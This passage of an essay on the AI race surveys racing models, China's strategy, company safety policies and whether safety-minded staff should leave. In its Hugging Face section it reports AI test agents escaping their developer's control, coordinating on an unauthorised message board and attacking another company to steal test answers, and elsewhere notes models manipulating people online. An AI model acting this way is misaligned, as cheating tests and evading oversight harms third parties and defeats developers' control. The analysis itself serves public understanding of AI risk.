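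The companies plainly are racing, but that doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026) illustrates this in *AI as a Trojan horse race* with chess champions who play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake because the event is not a chess tournament. The distinction matters because people use the race to justify exposing others to danger and giving up on persuading their rivals to slow down. Both justifications require that racing really is in each side's interest.

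Grace compares the companies and countries racing to build AI to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one in before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so a neighbour bringing one in is a poor reason to bring in a bigger one.

The Trojan horse comparison leaves out that a rival's AI could harm us too. Suppose that losing control of AI is worse than losing to a rival and costs both sides 2, whoever built it. Without a disaster, we get 0 if we hold back and can expect 2 if we race. If the rival races alone and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, our expected payoff from holding back is −1. Joining the race raises it to 0 if the danger stays the same, and is the worse choice only if it pushes the danger above 75 percent. If the rival is certain to race, our decision therefore depends on how much a second racer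 adds to the danger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They deny that any rival is certain to, and argue that racing makes others more likely to race by convincing them that they have no choice. In June 1948, for example, Soviet leaders ordered more intensive work after overestimating America's.

### What a company loses by coming second

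A company that falls behind in AI loses customers and its investors' money, much as an exporter would. The loss would be greater if the market were winner-take-all, with the first to finish getting nearly all the gain. So far it has not worked that way, since four American companies are within months of one another and customers switch easily. Carmaking developed similarly. Benz's and Ford's companies survive, but Toyota and Tesla are just as important. The AI industry is young, though, and could still become winner-take-all, because few companies can afford the data centres and one whose AI did most of its research might leave the others behind for good.

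Even if a company lost the AI race completely to a commercial rival, no country would lose its independence. To claim that independence is at stake, a company has to cite the danger from China. That argument fails if only one company stops, because its American competitors would still be ahead of China. The argument that losing would be unacceptable applies to a halt by the whole American industry, which no chief executive can order alone.

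An executive might reply that another American company could use superintelligence to seize power. That is possible, but then the executive is asking everyone else to trust his own company with the same power.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026.

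According to the article, China's official plans show little sign of such a project. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state project would require. Several Chinese chief executives, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, but their companies spend far less on it than American companies do.

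Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite similar findings by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in public rhetoric or investment for the claim that China is racing to AGI. He also worked on the research behind Transformer's article, so his findings and the article are not independent.

Anthropic reads China's intentions differently, noting that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists hope AI will let their forces match and eventually surpass the American armed forces. Both accounts may be accurate, because a government can want better weapons and factories without betting on superintelligence. But China's current actions partly reflect its shortage of advanced chips, and its aims could change if it had more. The Soviet hydrogen bomb also began as a side project. AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* describes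 only a few physicists working on it in 1948, while the atomic bomb had priority.

American policy may influence China's approach to AI. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

A country that isn't racing for superintelligence hasn't necessarily agreed to hold back, and Chinese companies are still following the American ones closely. But in the stag hunt above, holding back makes sense for a government if its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Outsiders don't know enough about China's aims to say whether the odds are that good, but what they do know is a strong reason not to put the odds at zero, as people do when they treat "the Chinese won't pause" as a settled fact.

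## How can the race itself cause a catastrophe?

AI may differ from oil because a company that joins the AI race can lead all the others to take less care. It then adds more danger than its own model poses, and this extra danger, called the spur in the formula for net harm, remains even if a rival would have built the same model. A second oil exporter doesn't make the first one's oil any dirtier, and if either would sell the same barrel, the damage to the climate is the same whichever of them sells it.

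### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

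Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.7, so it scores 0.1. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.2 and wins, and there is a 70 percent chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

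Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ µ. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth the safety level times the enmity, because the AI has to work before it matters whose it is. But with *n* teams, this one would have won anyway in 1 out of *n* cases, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost, which happens when:

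*safety level = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)*

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. But it gains as much as before from cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues plotted their results for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when µ is 1. At that value, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

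| | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everybody knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, everybody knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams take fewer risks when there is less enmity between them. The danger is lowest when nobody knows how the teams compare. If everybody knows, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. If it took any more care, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A leader that is 0.1 ahead at enmity 1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

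Some conditions make the race safer. If µ is 2 instead of 1, so that skill matters more than risk-taking, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose complete safety even at enmity 1. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and when there are many teams, the best one is rarely weak.

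Suppose a third team joins two others at enmity 1, and nobody knows any team's capability. Every team's safety level falls from a half to a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The newcomer can truthfully say that somebody else would have built the AI anyway. But its entry has made the AI more dangerous, even in the two out of three cases where another team wins.

### Later models

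*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, relaxes both assumptions. In its model, a small lead improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. Emery, Park and Trager conclude that this knowledge increases the danger only when a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race. They also find more danger when the losers' systems can cause disasters too, because the losers tend to have cut the most corners.

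*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, models states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a state far behind its rival gives up, while one that is closer, and hostile enough, gambles on an unsafe version. Between bitter rivals, the danger can fall when the one behind catches up. Making the technology safer can also backfire if it leads a state to deploy a more powerful version than it would otherwise have risked. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in people, as participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

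Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). As the number of companies grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company even if it stayed out, so "they may as well participate". Each company is right about its own position, but by racing it gives the others another reason to race.

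In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan quantifies how the race affects the risk of catastrophe. In the model, each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The race runs from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, because a catastrophe at one company destroys them all.

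Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three companies race, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The chance is 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four or five. In this version, an extra company adds danger only by making companies race harder. Two companies put 11 percent of their computing power into making AI more capable, three put in 50 percent, and four or five put in the maximum of 95 percent.

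If one of the three companies cuts this research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three cut back equally, the chance falls to 6 percent. These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the actual risk. Rivals may instead speed up when one company slows down a little, if the prize is small compared with what each surviving company would have anyway.

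Rivals can restrain each other without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that compete while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, the leader benefits from pausing until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself.

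Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so knowing about a rival only shows them how careful they can be without losing the race. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other over time and can respond.

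In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it harms winner and loser alike and a company can't protect itself by standing aside. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pausing does protect the leader. Competition can also make companies wait, according to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), because each would like to learn from what happens when a rival deploys first.

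In most of these models, an extra competitor can make the others more dangerous, but how much more depends on how decisive a lead is and what rivals can see.

### A race between countries

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of AI.

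At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States, especially if American racing provokes China to race too.

A race could lead to war by hurrying AI into military use, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Rivals also can't count AI the way they count missiles, so each might enter a confrontation believing it would win.

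If one side seemed close to a decisive advantage, the other might attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and either country seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

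The danger of losing control of AI is new. A race leaves less time for alignment research and takes money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn about safety. Even if most developers are careful, the least cautious one may decide the outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

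Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to work on safety when the danger is greatest, whereas a country in a close race can't. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, because the leader's safety level in its model rises with its lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack by China and that its government would want to use the lead for safety. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration.

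### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

In August, OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, one of the two organisations, found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days, where people had previously believed that only one or two were involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI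 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it helped convince Amodei that the industry must slow down. He worries that more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could cause a catastrophe. He thinks a group of such agents might be able to take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

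Amodei also doesn't see the attack as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he says every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. He runs one of OpenAI's competitors, so he has an interest in what people conclude about OpenAI, but his warning covers his own company too. His forecast of what agents will soon be able to do is much less certain than the findings about what they did in July.

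The incident shows that one company's mistake can harm others that had no part in it. It doesn't prove that competition caused the attack, because a company without rivals might have run the same test and made the same mistakes.

### Has competition weakened safeguards?

The clearest example is Anthropic, which dropped its promise on the risks of its own models. Its chief science officer defended the decision by pointing to competitors. This shows a company weakening a commitment under competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that Anthropic tested any model less.

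*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that in 2024 several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading AI companies because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They were well placed to know, although people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that developers often cut planned safety evaluations short after a rival announces a breakthrough. Outsiders can't check how often this happens without seeing the abandoned testing plans, which companies have little reason to publish. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports seeing such behaviour in the car and chemical industries. The expert suspects the pressure will be stronger in AI because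 the winner stands to take everything.

There is also evidence that AI labs sometimes act cautiously despite competition. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had rivals close behind during both that pause and its second one in September, as did Anthropic during its delay.

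Competition has weakened at least one important commitment, but companies can still slow down when they are worried enough. OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong, which is little comfort if the first serious accident might be too severe to recover from. Nobody has shown how much more testing the companies would do if they had no rivals.

### Nuclear accidents and false alarms

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a race that endangers everyone, including the winner. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His calculations were flawed, but some physicists stayed worried until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues recount that the test went ahead anyway, although Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

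In the Cold War, governments accepted a higher risk of accidents to keep their weapons ready to use. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first, although he knew that somebody down the chain of command might do something foolish. The United States also kept armed bombers in the air in case a surprise attack destroyed their bases. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed in Greenland with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but the crash scattered radioactive material over the ice.

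American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack many times. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

A false alarm can start a war only if there is an enemy who might really be attacking. If only one country had nuclear weapons, it would have no reason to believe a warning of nuclear attack. The danger of nuclear war by mistake therefore came from two rival countries both having the weapons. Competition between oil or coal producers does not create a danger of this kind.

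Governments could reduce the danger of nuclear weapons without giving them up. They fitted some warheads with locks that open only with a secret code, and the United States stopped its airborne alert flights after the Greenland crash. AI developers may find it harder to reduce the danger without giving up the technology, because an AI agent can cause harm during testing. Petrov also had a few minutes to doubt his computer's warning, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked for six days.

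No false alarm has yet started a nuclear war, which suggests that people can sometimes manage a dangerous rivalry for decades. But Rendall and colleagues argue that the long absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail, and that early success in aligning AI could make people complacent in the same way.

### Does one more competitor make a difference?

Even if a competitor would fully replace a company that quit, the company's participation makes no difference only if it doesn't also spur rivals to race harder. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, some team always builds the AI, yet adding a third team still raises the chance of disaster by 17 percentage points.

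But joining has less effect as the field grows. With enmity and µ both at 1 and nobody knowing any team's capability, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75 to 80 percent, while an eleventh raises it only from 90 to 91. In Gan's main version, a fifth company changes nothing because the other four are already racing as hard as they can. The real industry, with its four leading American companies, may be near that point. If it has reached it, one company could leave without slowing the others.

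Gan also tried a version in which each company adds its own danger as well as affecting the pace. The total risk then rises with each added company up to five, the most he tried. This version fits the attack on Hugging Face better, because every company that trains powerful agents has to test them, and each set of tests is another chance for something to go wrong. If OpenAI had stayed out of the industry, Google and Anthropic would still have run their own tests, but not necessarily OpenAI's as well.

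Even a small effect matters if the catastrophe could kill everyone. In a world of eight billion people, one extra percentage point of risk means 80 million expected deaths. To use the no-difference version of the excuse, a company therefore needs good evidence that its own contribution to the risk is almost exactly zero, not just small compared with the whole industry's. But nobody has yet measured how much any company's presence changes what its rivals do.

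## Does being more careful than rivals justify taking part?

Anthropic's leaders believe that their company does change its rivals' behavior for the better. This is the most ambitious form of the argument that a worse competitor would otherwise take one's place. Williams's George could claim only to do less harm than the keener chemist who would take the job if he refused it. Amodei claims that Anthropic can also reduce the danger from companies it doesn't control, so that AI poses less risk overall than it would if Anthropic didn't exist.

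Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Good practices attract good researchers, and a rival that keeps losing recruits over some practice has a reason to copy it. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. Detailed public analyses of the risks also help outsiders supervise the whole industry. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since rivals improve because it is in their own interest. He denies that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

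A company influences its rivals more when it leads them, but Amodei concedes that a leader also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. If so, a company that cared mainly about influence could stay some way behind the frontier and speed up the field less. Whether that would be a good trade depends on how quickly a company loses influence as it falls further behind, and Amodei gives no estimate. Anthropic is still one of the leaders, although he says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

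### What a careful newcomer adds

Suppose that four companies each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that these chances are independent, meaning that one company's failure makes another's no more or less likely. The chance that all four avoid a disaster is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81.5 percent, so the total risk is 18.5 percent. If a fifth company joins with an independent risk of only 2 percent, the total risk rises to about 20.2 percent, even though the new company is by far the most careful of the five.

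| Companies taking part | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Four at 5% | 18.5% |
| The same four, and a newcomer at 2% | 20.2% |
| Three at 5%, and a newcomer at 2% that has displaced the fourth | 16.0% |
| Four that the newcomer's example has brought down to 4%, and the newcomer at 2% | 16.8% |
| Four that the newcomer's competition has pushed up to 6%, and the newcomer at 2% | 23.5% |

So the newcomer has to drive out a rival or make the others safer, though a small effect would be enough. A 39 percent chance of displacing one rival would offset the risk it adds, as would an example that cut each rival's risk by about a tenth, from 5 to 4.5 percent. But an equally small effect in the other direction would make things a good deal worse.

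The calculation is more favourable to the newcomer if only the first company to build superintelligence can cause the disaster, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. If each company is equally likely to come first, the risk is 5 percent with four companies and 4.4 percent once the newcomer joins. If the newcomer comes first, none of the others can cause the disaster, so its greater care is enough to lower the risk, unless its arrival makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 5.75 percent or more. This is probably the best argument for a careful company taking part. It holds only if the first superintelligence determines what happens afterwards and nobody causes a catastrophe before it is built. AI can do harm before then, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

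The companies' risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because they train their models in similar ways and one flaw could cause all the models to fail. In the extreme case, the careful company's AI would fail only in circumstances where everyone else's failed too. The total risk would then be 5 percent whether the careful company stayed out, joined the other four or displaced one of them, because the remaining rivals would still fail in the same way.

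### Has Anthropic made its rivals safer?

There is little sign that Anthropic has displaced a rival. OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders left, is still at the frontier, as are Google and xAI. Anthropic has presumably won customers, chips and researchers that its rivals wanted, which may have slowed them a little.

It has probably not taken them evenly, though. A company with a reputation for caution attracts cautious people, who would otherwise have gone to whichever rival seemed the next most careful. That could leave the rest of the industry more reckless. If the newcomer's founders had been restraining their old employer, and that employer's risk rose from 5 to 7 percent when they left, the total in the example would be 21.9 percent.

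The evidence of influence is better. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework setting out the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. A law matters more than an example here because it also binds companies that don't care what recruits think of them. More recently, Anthropic gave outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

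All of this happened after Anthropic acted, but Anthropic may not have caused it. Other companies might have written safety frameworks anyway, under pressure from governments. Rivals can also copy a framework without its strictest promise, and Anthropic itself has withdrawn the promise to pause if its protections weren't ready. Nobody has measured how much the frameworks lowered the risk from any company, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's influence has produced even the one-tenth reduction in the example.

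The argument also works only if the newcomer's risk really is 2 percent. Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until August, points out that its models have manipulated people on the internet, and thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Hubinger believes the company is "trying its best" (quoted by Curi and colleagues), but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Trying harder than rivals lowers the risk only to the extent that somebody knows what to do. If nobody does, the most careful company's risk may be closer to 5 percent than to 2.

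### Why each company can think itself the safest

Bengio has remarked that every American company thinks it alone would deploy AI morally. The companies' leaders could all sincerely believe this, even though his remark sounds like an accusation of bad faith.

AI companies may measure carefulness differently. One might put most of its effort into studying what happens inside its models and another into releasing them gradually, and each will come first by its own standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Insiders also see their own company's precautions every day, including those that never become public, but hear about rivals mostly when something goes wrong.

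People find it easier to believe what lets them carry on. Bengio says that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and that he told himself others would find the necessary fixes in time. He was an academic without a large shareholding to protect, so executives have at least as much reason to distrust themselves.

Even without wishful thinking, the groups that decide to enter will tend to be the ones that underestimate their own risk. Suppose ten groups of engineers are each thinking of starting an AI company. All ten would run a 5 percent risk, but they misjudge it by varying amounts, and only the groups that put their own risk at 2 percent or less go ahead. Every company that enters will then sincerely believe it is safer than the rest, even though they all run the same 5 percent risk.

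If four companies each claim to be the safest, at most one can be right, so an outsider who knows nothing else can give the average claim at most a one-in-four chance of being true. Suppose the newcomer's claim that its risk is 2 percent also has a one-in-four chance of being true, and that otherwise its risk is 5 percent, like everyone else's. Its expected risk is then 4.25 percent. Displacing a rival would lower the total risk by 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.6, and joining without displacing anyone would raise it by 3.5 points instead of 1.6. To break even by displacement alone, the newcomer would need an 84 percent chance of driving out a rival, up from 39 percent.

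A company can make the worse-rival argument if it is safer than whoever would take its place, even if it isn't the safest. Several companies can be right about that at once, so one chance in four may be too harsh. But the company still has to know who would take its place, and its opinion of itself is still poor evidence. Actions that set a company back, such as Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model by at least six weeks, are better evidence, and so are outside checks. Anthropic now promises to ask external reviewers to publish their views on its risk reports, including where they disagree with it. The reviewers can tell the public a good deal about how careful Anthropic is, but much less about whether Google or OpenAI would be more careful without Anthropic.

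### How competitors entered the safety policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a clause that applies if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and still described it in 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

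It may do so only if it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledges the change publicly, keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim. The condition about overall risk is a form of the no-difference version of the argument, and the promise to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is a form of the worse-rival version.

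These conditions are stricter than critics of the clause might suppose, but they let the least careful developer determine how far the others can lower their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 10 and a reckless rival's have 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 and still be the more protective of the two. Other companies with a similar clause could then do the same. Perhaps no single reduction would meaningfully increase the risk, just as no single stolen bean made a villager hungry, but together the companies would have given up half their protection.

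OpenAI also takes its rivals' conduct into account in a less conspicuous way. It tells its internal safety advisers to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" when they judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, but it does not require anyone to disclose what difference this made.

Anthropic's older promise mentioned competitors less prominently. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. In the current version, in force since July, it separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

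An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular situations. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could do all the work of Anthropic's research staff or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
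| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case for its safety | "Meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitment to match a competitor's better precautions puts the race to the top in writing. But the appendix contains no commitment to delay when a careless competitor is level with Anthropic or just behind. The company would feel most pressure in that situation, which may well be the most likely one, since four American companies are within months of one another. Anthropic's postponement of its next model shows that it sometimes holds back when nothing forces it to, but in cases the appendix doesn't cover,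 it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

Anthropic also acted earlier than OpenAI's clause would allow, since OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave up its old commitment because it feared being overtaken during a pause, a situation that, by its own account, "has not yet arisen".

An insider who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so in the insider's view the company was making explicit what attentive readers already knew. The insider accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer promise.

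That defence is a better answer to the charge of bad faith than to a problem with the race to the top. A company that leads by example has to be willing to take precautions its rivals haven't taken yet. Each time it makes a precaution conditional on rivals taking it too, it gives them less of an example to follow.

### Who accepted the risk?

Both policies leave the companies to judge how much danger is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that companies have used talk of an arms race to take over a decision that belongs to the public. Their subject is mainly military AI, but they draw on a general account of risk by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide whether to accept it.

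Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Hubinger estimates a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. That is about 1 percent a year, a hundred times Starr's limit for each person, though everybody would die at once. Khlaaf and Myers West would not make this comparison, because they regard such fears as speculative. Anyone who shares Hubinger's fears, as many people at these companies do, can't dismiss the comparison so easily.

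The objection still applies if a careful company lowers the total risk. In the example, the newcomer that displaces a rival cuts the risk from 18.5 to 16.0 percent, but it also takes a 2 percent chance with the lives of people who never agreed to it. A surgeon may attempt a dangerous operation on a dying patient, but normally has to ask first. The surgeon can go ahead without asking if the patient is unconscious, but the public can say yes or no through its elected governments. A consequentialist will reply that 16.0 percent is better than 18.5 whoever approved it. Even if that is right, the company has reason to show its figures to people who could check them and refuse, because its estimate of how much good it does is the weakest part of its case.

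### Should careful people leave?

When Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, he described Anthropic's reasoning: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes the post and calls it the company's founding argument, as told by someone leaving because of it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up his equity when he left and quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

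Coxon had joined Anthropic only that summer and worked on pretraining, so he was not especially well placed to judge its safety research. But Hubinger, who leads much of that research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paddo points out that Amodei and Coxon agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei had just published a plan to keep building, but more slowly.

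Their agreement makes sense because Hubinger's 10 percent is the risk from AI as a whole. Someone can accept that figure and still believe that it would be 11 percent without Anthropic. Coxon's warning about the size of the danger therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, and Hubinger's reply doesn't support it. To settle the matter, they would need to know how the total risk would change without Anthropic.

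A month later Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained, and others who had built on his work, and urged those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal, which is to make the next model easier to ship. Bengio was also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that organisations like it lack time and "people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars to its work, so he is at least offering careful researchers an alternative.

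The example suggests why some of them hesitate. If the careful company closed, the total risk would fall from 20.2 to 18.5 percent, provided that its rivals didn't become more dangerous as a result. If only its safety staff left, the company's own risk might rise from 2 to 5 percent, which would raise the total to 22.6 percent. Benton says many of his former colleagues feel caught because they fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but also that they may be taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

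Whether someone should stay therefore depends heavily on what they work on. Coxon could be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, because pretraining research like Coxon's makes models more capable, while alignment research like Hubinger's is supposed to make them less dangerous. Bengio's appeal is hardest to assess because he directs it at people like Hubinger, whose departure could do the most harm. It makes sense if he is right that safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race, and if careful people can do more good elsewhere. Benton made roughly that second judgement when he left for METR, which tests AI companies' systems from outside. He thinks the public will not support slowing down while it can't see what the companies are doing.

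Employees who leave may also depend on those who stay to confirm what they say. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, while a similar resignation from Anthropic in February had reached about one million. Paddo attributes the difference to the replies, in which people who still worked at the companies confirmed Coxon's account. If they had all resigned earlier, Coxon would have had fewer insiders to back him up. But their staying would have done the public no good if they had all kept silent to protect their influence.

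## When have rivals agreed to hold back, and why did it work?

A company that is more careful than its rivals still leaves them free to carry on, but it could also try to persuade them to stop when it does. If it can persuade them, it can help make the prediction "a competitor will" false. Chemical companies, governments and biologists have all tried to get their rivals to stop with them, with very uneven results.

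### The ozone layer

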